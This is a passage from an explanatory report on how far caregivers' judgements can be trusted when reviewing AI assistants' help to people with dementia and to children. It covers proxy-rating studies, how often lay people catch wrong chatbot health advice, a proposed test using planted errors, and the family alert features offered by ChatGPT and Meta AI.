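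Familiarity with the person may explain the conflict better than job title does. A relief worker on a night shift can have the same title as the person's regular nurse but knows the person much less well. The Japanese nurses were each in charge of the person's care. The 2017 review includes one study in which nurses agreed more with residents if they were the resident's primary nurse, though the reviewers considered this study weaker than the others.

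Hussain and colleagues still recommend staff as proxies in care homes. Staff see residents daily and leave few questions blank, and their ratings best followed changes in residents' functioning. This recommendation can be reasonable even where agreement with residents is low, as it is on self-care. In Griffiths and colleagues' study, 76 per cent of residents said they had no problems with self-care, but only 14 per cent of staff and 10 per cent of relatives said the same about them. Staff and relatives see different parts of a resident's day, so when their answers nearly match, the residents are probably mistaken. For questions about uptake, then, a reviewer may do well to ask staff even though they agree less with the recipient.

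### Different yardsticks

Relatives and staff can rate the same person differently because they compare that person's life with different things. For their 2019 study, Robertson and colleagues also interviewed 12 relatives and 12 staff about how they had chosen a rating. Relatives compared the resident with the person they used to know, and talked about what the resident had lost to dementia. One niece said that when she thought of what her uncle used to be, he had no life at all. Relatives who had come to terms with the change gave better ratings.

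Staff tended to equate a resident's quality of life with the quality of their care. If the resident was clean, fed and kindly treated, staff considered the life a good one. One son objected that they were confusing the two. The interviews don't show that staff also compared a resident with the other residents, though it would be natural to do so. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that residents themselves may make that comparison, which could be one reason they rate their own lives so highly.

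Caregivers may judge AI help against different standards if the question doesn't specify one. Asked whether the assistant helps a woman with her letters, her daughter may say no because she remembers her mother doing the whole family's paperwork, while a home-care nurse may say yes because other clients leave their post unopened for weeks. Putting the comparison into the question avoids some of this disagreement: "Compared with the month before she had the assistant, does your mother deal with more of her letters, fewer, or about the same?"

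### Mothers, fathers and the age of the child

Most studies of children ask only one parent, usually the mother. Jalenques, Guiguet-Auclair and colleagues asked both in *Agreement between self-, mother and father proxy-reports on health-related quality of life* (2024). They studied 75 French adolescents aged 12 to 18 with Tourette syndrome, a condition that causes involuntary movements and sounds, along with 75 mothers and 63 fathers. A comparison group of 75 healthy adolescents and their parents answered the same questionnaires.

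Mothers' ratings usually matched the adolescents' own a little better than fathers' did. For psychological well-being, the ICC was 0.53 for mothers and 0.34 for fathers, and for body image it was 0.60 and 0.31. The confidence intervals overlap, so mothers' advantage is uncertain. Mothers rated their children significantly lower than the children rated themselves in five of nine areas, while fathers did so in only one. But when mothers and fathers were compared directly, their ratings differed significantly only for the adolescent's relationship with the parents.

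Mothers, fathers and adolescents barely agreed about their relationship. The ICC was 0.07 between mothers and adolescents, 0.13 between fathers and adolescents, and 0.02 between the parents. Mothers rated the relationship 16 points higher out of 100 than their children did. Caregivers seem to be poor judges of anything they are a party to.

Mothers who were less satisfied with their own social lives underrated their child's psychological well-being by more. The researchers also tested the mothers' anxiety and depression scores, but the final model did not include them.

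Jalenques and colleagues cite an earlier study of children with tics in which parents' ratings correlated strongly with those of children aged 8 to 11, but not significantly with those of children aged 12 to 17. The study included only 26 adolescents, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The proposed explanation is that teenagers tell their parents less. They may also tell a chatbot things they don't tell their parents, in which case parents would know even less about how it had helped. Teenagers can usually answer for themselves, so the reviewer seldom needs a parent's guess.

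### When caregivers rate higher than recipients

Caregivers usually give lower ratings than the people they care for, but sometimes they give higher ones. In *Health-Related Quality of Life in Kindergarten Children with Developmental Language Disorder*, Boukouvala, Hyphantis and colleagues (2023) studied 53 Greek children aged five and six who had trouble expressing themselves in speech. The children answered the PedsQL, a quality-of-life questionnaire, with a speech therapist while their mothers filled in the parents' form in the waiting room. The mothers' ratings averaged 13.3 points higher on a 100-point scale. Intraclass correlations between the mothers' and children's ratings ranged from −0.05 to 0.07, so a mother's rating gave almost no information about her own child's.

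Boukouvala and colleagues suggest that mothers underestimate a language disorder because it is a hidden impairment. The forms may also have contributed, because mothers had five options for each question and children had three. A child with a slight problem had to score either 50 or 100, while the mother could choose 75. The setting may also matter, because the children gave their answers to a therapist without their mothers in the room.

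The French study has neither of these problems, because parents and adolescents answered identical questions at home, but whether parents gave higher or lower ratings than their children still depended on the family. Parents of adolescents with Tourette syndrome rated their child's psychological well-being 14 to 15 points lower than the adolescents did, while parents of healthy adolescents rated it slightly higher. Parents may overestimate distress when they know that something is wrong and underestimate it when they have no reason to look for it.

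If that explanation is right, a reviewer can't assume that caregivers will be too harsh on an AI assistant. Someone who didn't see the conversation can't see most of the harm a bad answer does. A father may look for signs of fear every time if he knows that a chatbot once frightened his son, but he may not look at all if he has only heard that it helps with homework.

### What the caregiver stands to gain or lose

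Some caregivers have a stake in the answer. For *Exploring the views of being a proxy* (2019), Caiels, Rand and colleagues held focus groups with 35 paid carers, who worried that choosing the lowest rating for a client would reflect badly on them. For example, a client might be unwashed because he refuses to wash, not because anyone neglected him. A nurse Robertson and colleagues interviewed in 2019 found it upsetting to think that a resident had a poor life, because it made her wonder, "is it something I'm doing?"

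Whether a caregiver's stake will raise or lower their ratings is harder to predict. In the one study in the 2017 review that looked at this, relatives who helped pay for a care home gave lower ratings of the resident's life, although one might expect them to defend their choice by rating it highly. The reviewers think the payments may have been a burden.

No study here measures how interests affect caregivers' ratings of AI, so the rest is reasoning. A son who chose the assistant and pays for it may not want to hear that it was a mistake. If it has cut his mother's calls to him from six a day to one, he has a reason to like it even if it isn't solving her problems. A paid carer who thinks the assistant might replace her has a reason to dislike it. Griffiths and colleagues point out that in trials of social treatments, researchers often can't hide from proxies who is getting the treatment.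 A reviewer comparing two versions of an assistant may be able to hide from the caregiver which version the recipient has, and should do so.

The conflict is worst when the conversation is about the caregiver. Suppose the mother had asked the assistant whether her daughter was allowed to keep her bank card. Good advice might include talking to someone outside the family, and the daughter could easily resent that, particularly if she had done nothing wrong. A low rating from her would then be weak evidence that the advice was bad. Someone else should judge that conversation, even if the daughter is the best person to ask about everything else.

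### Rules for choosing

The ISOQOL task force reviewed guidance on proxies, as Lapin and colleagues report, and turned its findings into a checklist for researchers. The task force recommends setting criteria in advance for who may act as a proxy, using the same proxy throughout, reporting the proxy's relationship to the patient, and considering how emotionally involved or neutral the proxy is. The checklist was written for health studies and doesn't include a minimum amount of contact between proxy and patient. The rules below adapt it to AI help and add a second caregiver, but nobody has tested them.

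1. Require contact during the period in question. Griffiths and colleagues looked for another proxy if the first had not spent time with the resident in the weeks the questions covered. For AI help, the caregiver should have seen the recipient between the advice and the time when its result would show. The daughter qualifies for the council's letter, since she was in the flat on Tuesday and will be back before the form is due.

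2. Match the person to the question. If a nurse fills the mother's pill box every morning, she is the one to ask about the tablet, and the daughter is the one to ask about the post.

3. Exclude anyone the conversation was about, and note who chose the assistant, who pays for it and whose work it saves.

4. Ask the same person each time. If a husband falls ill and his son takes over the ratings, the average could drop by about 0.1 on the EQ-5D, going by Orgeta and colleagues' figures, without any change in the recipient. When a change is unavoidable, both caregivers should rate the same week, so that the reviewer can see how far apart they are.

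5. Record the relationship, how often the two meet, whether they live together, and how strained the caregiver feels. Arons and colleagues propose using the caregiver's own quality of life to correct their ratings. It is safer to keep it as a note beside the rating, because strain may be a sign that the recipient really is doing badly.

6. Ask a second caregiver where possible, preferably one who sees a different part of the recipient's life. Two daughters who talk on the phone every night will share their mistakes, so averaging their answers gains less than averaging a daughter's and a nurse's. They should answer separately. This costs effort, and Hussain and colleagues warn that relatives were hard to recruit and often dropped out of the care-home trial. If only one good caregiver is available, the reviewer should spend the time on asking that person properly instead of adding a cousin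 who visits at Christmas.

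## Testing whether a caregiver can spot wrong advice

The daughter is a good person to ask about the council's form, but that doesn't qualify her to judge advice about medicines. Studies of parents and other lay people suggest that they notice some wrong health advice from AI, miss a good deal of it, and object to some correct advice. It is worth measuring how often a caregiver makes each kind of mistake before a reviewer relies on their opinion of whether advice is correct.

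### Knowing the person and knowing the subject

Some errors are easiest to spot if you know the person, and others if you know the subject. Aguirre, Hilsabeck and colleagues (2024) found both kinds in *Assessing the Quality of ChatGPT Responses to Dementia Caregivers' Questions*. They gave ChatGPT-3.5, a model long out of date, 60 questions that dementia caregivers had posted on Reddit, and had three dementia clinicians score the answers. Four answers contained factual errors. Thirteen misread the caregiver's situation, for example by recommending something the caregiver had already tried or suggesting a short hospital stay for someone already in hospital. Twenty-two left out something the clinicians thought important, such as what to do if the person refuses to take a driving test.

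The caregivers who wrote those posts could probably have caught most of the 13 misreadings immediately, because they knew what they had tried and where their relative was. Knowing a relative well helps much less with omissions. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives the example of a parent who asks a chatbot how to manage a child's fever. The chatbot doesn't mention that a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. Everything it does say may be true, which would leave the parent no false statement to notice. The advice about the mother's tablet was also incomplete, because the assistant never asked what the tablet was.

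Parents can tell a reviewer things about a child's likely reaction that a doctor can't. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), parents judged replies by how a child would read them, what the child might feel, and what the child might do next. A few worried that a suggestion to "try it at home" would plant an idea. Most were concerned when a chatbot took a question too literally and didn't find out why the child was asking. These judgements are useful, but they are more about whether a child would follow the advice and how the child would experience it than about whether it is correct.

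### Comparing AI text with professionals' text

In *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues (2024) asked 116 parents to rate texts about children's health written either by an expert or by ChatGPT under an expert's supervision. Parents rated both kinds of text similarly for expertise, trustworthiness and accuracy. Where their ratings differed, they trusted the ChatGPT text more, thought it more accurate, and said they would be more likely to rely on it.

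In the University of Kansas's account of the experiment, *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children's health care information*, Lynch (2024) writes that parents trust AI more than health professionals when they don't know who wrote the text. That overstates the result, since most ratings hardly differed. The experiment also can't show whether parents notice errors. Lynch reports that some early ChatGPT drafts contained incorrect information, but the supervising expert presumably removed it before any parent saw the text.

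Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, did include poor answers. They took patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them. Four doctors rated the AI's answers for accuracy. The researchers chose 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 doctors' answers, and showed each participant ten.

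In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In another, 96 people judged whether each answer was valid without being told its source. They accepted 95 per cent of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87 per cent of the low-accuracy ones and 81 per cent of the doctors' answers. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the rest.

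"Low accuracy" meant that most of the four doctors had rated the answer "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and most were under 50. The study is still good evidence that lay people can find a weak answer convincing, but it is weaker evidence of how often current models give one.

Personal experience of an illness may not help people recognise AI text either. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, tested people on advice about diabetes and back pain. Neither living with the condition nor training in recognising AI text made a detectable difference to how well they told AI advice from human advice. But this skill is of little use for reviewing advice, because both doctors and AI can be right or wrong. A caregiver may still notice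 that an answer gives the wrong dose even if they can't tell who wrote it.

### How many errors lay people notice

The most direct evidence comes from Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about five health problems. For each problem, two answers were accurate and one was inaccurate. After each answer, participants said how much they agreed that it was accurate.

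| Health problem | Disagreed with the wrong answer | Disagreed with each of the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 42% | 12% and 3% |
| Rash | 58% | 18% and 5% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 10% and 16% |
| Heartburn | 77% | 13% and 11% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 17% and 30% |

Overall, participants rejected 58 per cent of the wrong advice, accepted 23 per cent of it as accurate and were neutral about the rest. They also rejected 14 per cent of the right advice. They did worst on chest pain and on headache with disturbed vision, where bad advice can be very dangerous. They did much better on a child's fever, although nearly a third rejected one of the correct answers.

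Each topic had only one wrong answer, so the differences may reflect how obvious each mistake was. The researchers decided which answers were wrong without having a clinician check. They also asked participants about accuracy every time, which probably made them more alert than someone reading an answer at home.

Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's study rejected far more bad advice than those in Shekar and colleagues' study, who rejected only 13 per cent of the low-accuracy answers. The most likely explanation is that Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI to write inaccurate answers, while GPT-3's were its own weak attempts. Real errors by a good assistant are probably more like GPT-3's, which would make a caregiver's task harder than the table suggests.

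Denecke and Gabarron found no clear link between trust in the answers and age, experience with medical chatbots or confidence in understanding health information. However, they tested whether these traits went with more trust overall, not whether they helped people separate right answers from wrong ones. Their findings therefore don't show whether a reviewer could pick out good judges by asking about their background.

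A caregiver's general wariness of AI is also a poor guide to whether they can spot wrong advice. In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, parents of children with chronic rheumatic conditions doubted that ChatGPT's medical information would be accurate. But the parents in Leslie-Miller and colleagues' experiment, who didn't know which text was ChatGPT's, trusted it at least as much as an expert's. A caregiver who distrusts every answer will object to right and wrong ones alike, so their objections don't help a reviewer tell which are which.

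Checking an outside source should help more. *Why we believe chatbots* (2026) points out that the cues people use to judge a chatbot's answer come from the same system that wrote it, so they carry no independent information about accuracy. A medicine leaflet does provide independent information. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many said they check AI output, for instance against other online sources. The survey does not measure whether these checks find mistakes.

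Many people don't seem to ask a professional about medical information from AI. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a 2026 survey of 115 patients and relatives, found that 62 per cent were at least moderately concerned about the accuracy of this information, but 78 per cent had never discussed it with a health professional.

### What dementia caregivers' ratings of chatbots measured

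In several studies, dementia caregivers rated chatbots highly, but in most of them the caregivers were receiving the advice themselves. A daughter who says a chatbot helped her cope is reporting her own experience, which is different from judging advice given to her mother.

In *The PDC30 Chatbot*, Cheng and Ng (2025) had 21 family caregivers in Hong Kong spend two weeks using a chatbot based on a caregiving guidebook. On five-point scales, the caregivers' average ratings were 4.5 for ease of use, 3.8 for how easy the answers were to understand, 4.3 for helpfulness, 4.1 for satisfaction and 4.2 for whether they would recommend it. Cheng and Ng did not ask them whether the answers were correct. One caregiver wrote that the chatbot's advice was better than the social worker's. Another, whose father had mild dementia, suggested that the questions so far might not have been hard enough to test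 it.

Shi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design*, interviewed 16 caregivers while they tried a chatbot called Carey for an hour. Fifteen called it helpful or very helpful. One of them noted that its advice matched what a dementia support group had said, which is a reasonable check if the group was right and had covered the subject. The same person worried that Carey might use inaccurate information and wanted to consult an original source or a doctor. The researchers had tested Carey's answers beforehand to keep out misinformation, so the caregivers may have had few errors to find.

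In *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 raters how far they agreed that "the response is accurate". Only two of the raters were family caregivers, and the other ten were nurses, doctors and social workers. The researchers did not compare the ratings with a list of known errors, so a high score could mean that the answers were accurate or that the raters had missed the mistakes.

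The ratings are still useful. A caregiver who can't follow an answer can't use it, and someone who finds a chatbot comforting at three in the morning has been helped. But a reviewer can't use a satisfaction score of 4.1 as evidence that the advice was right.

### Parents and child-development experts

A caregiver and an expert can also disagree about a conversation with no factual errors. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Each read excerpts from real conversations between young people and characters on Character.ai, an AI companion platform.

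Parents tended to react to single events. If a conversation mentioned self-harm or turned romantic, they often rated it as high risk immediately. Experts paid more attention to patterns, such as whether a young person kept returning to self-harm or was spending more and more time with the character. But one expert thought any mention of suicide should be reported, as it would be in counselling.

A parent who looks only for alarming events may overlook a dependence that builds up through hundreds of harmless messages. Someone who waits for a pattern may react too late to the first serious warning. A reviewer could ask a parent to flag events and a specialist to look at the longer record.

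Parents and experts also disagreed about values. Parents often asked whether a character supported what they taught at home. One objected to a storyline that resembled cheating because she had tried to teach her children that commitment matters. Experts cared more about whether a conversation helped a teenager practise skills such as setting boundaries or asking for help, and they liked replies that offered several points of view. Yu and colleagues note that experts may see a reply affirming a teenager's same-sex attraction as supportive, while a more conservative parent may see it as harmful.

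More knowledge wouldn't settle that disagreement, so a reviewer shouldn't count the parent's objection as either a detected error or a false alarm. The form should have separate boxes for "this is factually wrong" and "this is not what I want my child to hear". The study is small, and the parents were reading conversations that other people's children had. They might have judged differently if they had known the child.

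### A test with known errors

A reviewer can test whether a caregiver can spot wrong advice by adding answers that contain known errors to the ones the caregiver reads. Nobody has yet tried the procedure proposed below with caregivers.

1. **Collect answers on the subjects the caregiver will review.** Someone qualified confirms which ones are right. Results on heartburn may say little about chest pain.
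2. **Make some of them wrong.** The qualified person changes a dose or a date, or takes out a warning. The tone and length should stay the same, so that the caregiver can't spot the altered answers by their style.
3. **Mix the right and wrong answers.** The reviewer tells the caregiver that some contain errors, but not how many.
4. **Ask for "right", "wrong" or "don't know".** Caregivers should be free to look things up if they could do so in the real review.
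5. **Work out two rates:** the share of wrong answers the caregiver flags as wrong, and the share of right answers the caregiver flags as wrong.
6. **Explain the errors afterwards.** The recipient should never see the altered answers, and the caregiver shouldn't go home believing one of them.

Suppose that a caregiver flags 60 per cent of wrong answers and 30 per cent of right ones, and that 5 per cent of the assistant's real answers are wrong. All three figures are invented. Out of 1,000 real answers, the caregiver's verdicts would look like this:

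| | Caregiver flags it | Caregiver approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Answer is right | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 315 | 685 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 315 answers the caregiver flags, or about 10 per cent, are wrong. Right answers are so much more common than wrong ones that even a moderate rate of false alarms produces far more mistaken flags than correct ones. Of the 685 answers the caregiver approves, 20 are wrong, or 2.9 per cent.

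The flags are still useful. A pharmacist who checked 315 answers at random would find about 16 errors, while checking the 315 flagged answers would find nearly twice as many. Approval is less useful, because it lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 5 per cent to 2.9 per cent, which may be good enough for low-stakes advice but not for advice about a blood thinner.

The table repeats the calculation with measured rates. It keeps the assumption that 5 per cent of answers are wrong, and counts Shekar and colleagues' low-accuracy answers as wrong.

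| Source of the rates | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are real errors | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented caregiver | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 58% | 14% | 18% | 2.5% |
| Shekar and colleagues | 13% | 5% | 12% | 4.6% |

At the rates from Shekar and colleagues, 4.6 per cent of the answers a caregiver approved would be wrong, compared with 5 per cent of all answers, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from the caregiver's approval.

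A reviewer could easily misread the test by looking at the share of the caregiver's flags that were correct. If the test has 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones, the invented caregiver flags 12 of the wrong answers and six of the right ones, so two-thirds of the flags are correct. In the real review, only a tenth would be, because wrong answers are much rarer there. The rates at which the caregiver flags wrong and right answers can carry over from the test to the review, but the share of correct flags can't. The reviewer also needs to estimate how often the assistant is wrong by having a professional check a random sample of its answers. If the assistant were wrong 30 per cent of the time, 46 per cent of the same caregiver's flags would be correct, but 20 per cent of the answers the caregiver approved would be wrong.

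A test needs a rule, set in advance, for how to count "don't know" answers. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, counting neutral answers as flags would raise the share of wrong advice caught from 58 to 77 per cent and the share of right advice flagged from 14 to 25 per cent. For advice about medicines, catching more wrong advice is probably worth the extra false alarms.

Short tests are also imprecise. If a caregiver catches six out of ten wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 31 to 83 per cent. With 30 out of 50, the range narrows to 46 to 72 per cent, but few caregivers will read 50 wrong answers and at least as many right ones. A short test can still show that a caregiver misses nearly everything. For more exact rates, the reviewer needs to pool results from many caregivers, and those rates will describe the group better than they describe any one caregiver.

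### Questions for a qualified person

Even a caregiver who does well on the test should not have the last word where a missed error could do serious harm. These questions should go to someone qualified:

- **Is this medicine, dose or combination safe?** This includes late and missed doses.
- **Can these symptoms wait?** Chest pain and fever in a young baby are obvious cases. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* also describes a child who passed out during sport, where the chatbot failed to ask about possible heart problems.
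- **Is it safe to stop?** The same paper gives the example of a heavy drinker who asks how to quit and gets no warning that withdrawal can be dangerous.
- **Did the answer leave out a warning or a question?** A lay reader has little chance of noticing this.
- **Is the advice right about the law, benefits or housing?** The explanation of the council's letter belongs here.

The experts who judge the advice should be qualified in its subject. In *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, a 2025 study of answers about children's coughs, general paediatricians rated the answers more favourably than lung specialists did. The researchers think the specialists may have been better at noticing omissions, but their lower ratings don't prove this.

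Professionals should take the test too. In the 2026 pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians, most of them nurses, accepted half of the wrong AI recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones. They did no better than the lay people in Denecke and Gabarron's study, although the cases were different and may have been harder.

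To judge the advice about the mother's tablet, the pharmacist may need to know what else she takes, and whether she sometimes takes a tablet from the wrong compartment instead of the right one. The daughter is the person to ask about that.

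## Deciding what the caregiver sees of the conversation

The daughter has read all three of the assistant's answers on her mother's phone, so she knows what it told her mother to do. Many caregivers see only a summary, an alert, or what happened afterwards. A caregiver who sees too little has to guess, but showing everything reduces the recipient's privacy and may change what they ask next time.

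### Five kinds of material

The table applies five kinds of material to the mother's Monday. It is reasoning from the invented case, not the result of a trial.

| Material | What the daughter would learn | What she would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every question and answer, word for word | How her mother took the answers and what she did next | The most reading and the greatest loss of privacy |
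| AI-written summary | That her mother asked about a tablet, an appointment and a letter | Possibly the day it gave, and that it never asked which tablet | Little reading, but she has to trust the summary |
| Alert about a flagged topic | Perhaps that medicine came up | Anything the system doesn't flag, such as the appointment | Little reading, with a risk of false alarms and false reassurance |
| Usage figures | That her mother asked three questions that afternoon | What they were about | Almost no reading and little loss of privacy |
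| Only what happened afterwards | The empty compartment, the card and the blank form | Whether the assistant had any part in it | No reading, but she may find out too late |

None of these would be enough for the daughter to catch the wrong appointment day, because she needs both the transcript and the card on the fridge. She needs the transcript for the letter too. She can see that the form is blank, but without the transcript she might assume that the assistant never mentioned it.

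A summary can hide the errors a reviewer is looking for. "Helped with an eye clinic appointment" is a fair description of the second exchange, but it leaves out the wrong day. A summary is even less likely to mention a question the assistant failed to ask. If the assistant summarises its own conversation, it may repeat its mistakes in the same confident tone. It would be safer to have a different system write the summary and quote every date, dose and instruction word for word.

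It is also better for the daughter to write down what she finds on the table and in the pill box before she reads the conversation. If she reads a clear explanation of the letter first, she may look around the flat for signs that it worked.

### What parents notice and what they miss

A caregiver who reads a full transcript may still miss what mattered in it. The most detailed evidence comes from *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026), which compared how parents and teenagers write about young people's use of AI companions.

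They started with all 3.2 million posts from six parenting and two teenage Reddit communities from January 2023 to mid-July 2026. After dropping deleted posts, duplicates, bare links and very short posts, they searched for AI product names and words such as "chatbot". That left 10,780 posts. An AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, then picked out 1,628 that named a companion app or described someone using AI for company, emotional support, roleplay or therapy. Two people checked 200 of the model's decisions and mostly agreed with it (kappa 0.82).

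To code the posts, the researchers revised published lists of uses, risks and parenting strategies while reading 219 posts. They found no existing list of benefits for young people, so they built one from the posts. A larger model, GPT-5.4, then applied the resulting 20 codes to all 1,628 posts. A post could have several codes or none.

| What the post mentions | Teenagers' posts (1,489) | Parents' posts (139) |
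|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or personal advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues explain the differences by what a parent can see from outside the conversation. On their account, parents raise dependence almost as often as teenagers do because they catch the child awake, chatting for hours every night. Explicit messages stand out when a parent scans the log. A conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other chat, so parents miss the emotional support in it.

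The strategies parents described fit this explanation. Parents wrote about restricting access in 39 per cent of posts and monitoring use in 37 per cent, often after discovering something. They wrote about using the AI together with the child in only 3 per cent.

Visibility is probably only part of the explanation. Parents described emotional support or advice in 27 posts but named emotional support as a benefit in only seven, so some knew about this use and didn't consider it good. Teenagers mentioned romantic or sexual use in a quarter of their posts but rarely called sexual content a risk. In both cases, parents and teenagers seem to disagree about the value of something both can see.

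The two main comparisons also differ in how reliably they were measured. On a test set of 100 posts, the model's coding closely matched the human coders' for sexual content as a risk (kappa 0.85), but only moderately for emotional support as a benefit (kappa 0.57).

The sample has bigger problems. It contains more than ten times as many posts from teenagers as from parents. Chance can't easily explain a gap between 27 and 5 per cent, but parents often post because they have just found something alarming, which would inflate their share of risks. Some of the parents were writing about young children, and Reddit's teenagers aren't typical of teenagers in general. The researchers also didn't match parents with their own children, so the study can't show that any particular parent missed anything. It left out posts about using general assistants only for homework and other practical tasks, which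 are closer to the mother's questions about her appointment and letter.

A reviewer could choose a few conversations at random and ask the parent the same questions about each. The reviewer should not hand over a month of transcripts and ask for an overall verdict, because the parent will probably remember the one explicit message and overlook the 20 ordinary exchanges that helped. Sampling would also save reading time, which can be considerable. One parent in the Reddit study described a child who talked to an app for three hours a night.

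### What parents asked to see

Parents mostly ask for alerts. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, researchers interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 about 12 simulated exchanges, each with one message from a child and one reply from a chatbot. The children's messages included "I love you", a request for a cruel joke about a schoolmate, and a question about how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught.

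An AI model wrote the exchanges, and four other parents rated 66 of them for realism and for how much they would worry. The researchers kept the ones that seemed realistic and that the four parents disagreed about. This produced good material for interviews, but the exchanges were not a typical sample, so the study can't show how often parents worry about ordinary conversations.

Twenty of the 24 parents worried about what the child might intend, often even when the chatbot had refused to help. Thirteen thought the reply missed the point of the question. Ten objected to how it handled the danger or gave the information, and eight thought it was too hard for a child to follow.

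Parents wanted the chatbot to do more than block answers. Nineteen wanted it to correct the child's thinking, for example by explaining that a locked door is usually locked for a reason. Seventeen wanted it to ask what the child meant or show more sympathy, and 16 wanted it to send the child to a parent or another source of help. Fourteen wanted it to refuse or leave out part of the answer.

When the researchers asked parents what they would like to know about such exchanges, 20 wanted an alert when something worrying came up, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Many chose more than one. Parents liked alerts because they wouldn't have to supervise every conversation but could still step in when a child seemed to be in trouble. One parent saw no need to hear about the "I love you" exchange at once and wanted a weekly summary instead. Parents of younger children asked for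 transcripts more often than parents of older ones.

However, a parent who gets this kind of alert may learn that a son asked about fire, but not whether the chatbot's answer was any good. A transcript includes the answer, but a parent who is shocked by the question may still rate a sensible reply poorly. A reviewer who wants to evaluate the assistant should ask separately whether the question was worrying and whether the answer helped.

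Single exchanges also leave out whatever builds up over a conversation. The researchers piloted longer dialogues, but parents took three to five times as long to check them and raised much the same concerns. They used short ones for this practical reason, while accepting that some harms appear only after several turns. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), which tested how chatbots respond to young people's mental health problems, found that models often gave appropriate answers in brief exchanges but did much worse in long ones. A caregiver who sees one good reply could therefore approve an assistant that goes wrong later in the conversation. A single exchange also cannot show whether a child is becoming dependent.

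### What ChatGPT and Meta AI show families

Neither OpenAI nor Meta gives parents the transcripts that 13 of those 24 wanted. The table shows what the companies offer, according to their help pages and announcements from 2026.

| Feature | What the family member sees | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental controls | A short alert naming the type of concern | Serious signs of self-harm or disordered eating, or the closure of an account over violence |
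| ChatGPT Trusted Contact, for adults | A short message that suicide came up, asking the contact to check in | Talk of suicide that reviewers consider a serious concern |
| Meta AI topic insights | Up to ten broad topics from the past seven days | Any question with enough context to sort into a topic |

A parent and a teenager have to link their ChatGPT accounts before OpenAI can send the parent any alerts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and eating before the company notifies the parent. The parent can't read the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide it. Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

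Trusted Contact, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), is the closest equivalent for an adult such as the mother. The user names one adult, who has to accept within a week. If an automated system detects a possible danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the notification, usually aiming to finish in under an hour. The notification leaves out all details of the chat to protect the user's privacy. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that a notification may not reflect exactly what the user is going through.

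If the mother had been using ChatGPT with her daughter as her trusted contact, the daughter would not have received a message about anything that happened on Monday, because the feature covers suicide, not missed tablets or wrong dates. The user also has to set it up, which someone with dementia may no longer be able to do alone.

Meta's list covers more subjects but gives little detail about each. Teenagers see the same topics as their parents, but the parents don't see the messages or Meta AI's replies. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* gives the example of a question about how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him, which appears as "Relationships". When a teenager asks about any part of a topic, the parent sees all of its possible sub-topics, so a question about a sprained ankle and one about drugs would look the same. According to Meta's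 *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), the list also includes the topics of questions that Meta AI didn't answer, so a parent can't tell from a topic whether the teenager got any help.

In July, Meta said it would also alert parents if a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide risk* (2026). In October it extended parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app, as MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. According to *Understanding Parents' Desires*, the controls other large companies offered in 2025 mostly let parents choose whether, when and where a child could use AI. Google, for example, let parents switch Gemini on or off.

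These are safety features, and the companies don't present them as a way to judge advice. A reviewer who wants a caregiver to assess whether an answer helped will usually have to get the conversation from the recipient.

### A test of ChatGPT's alerts

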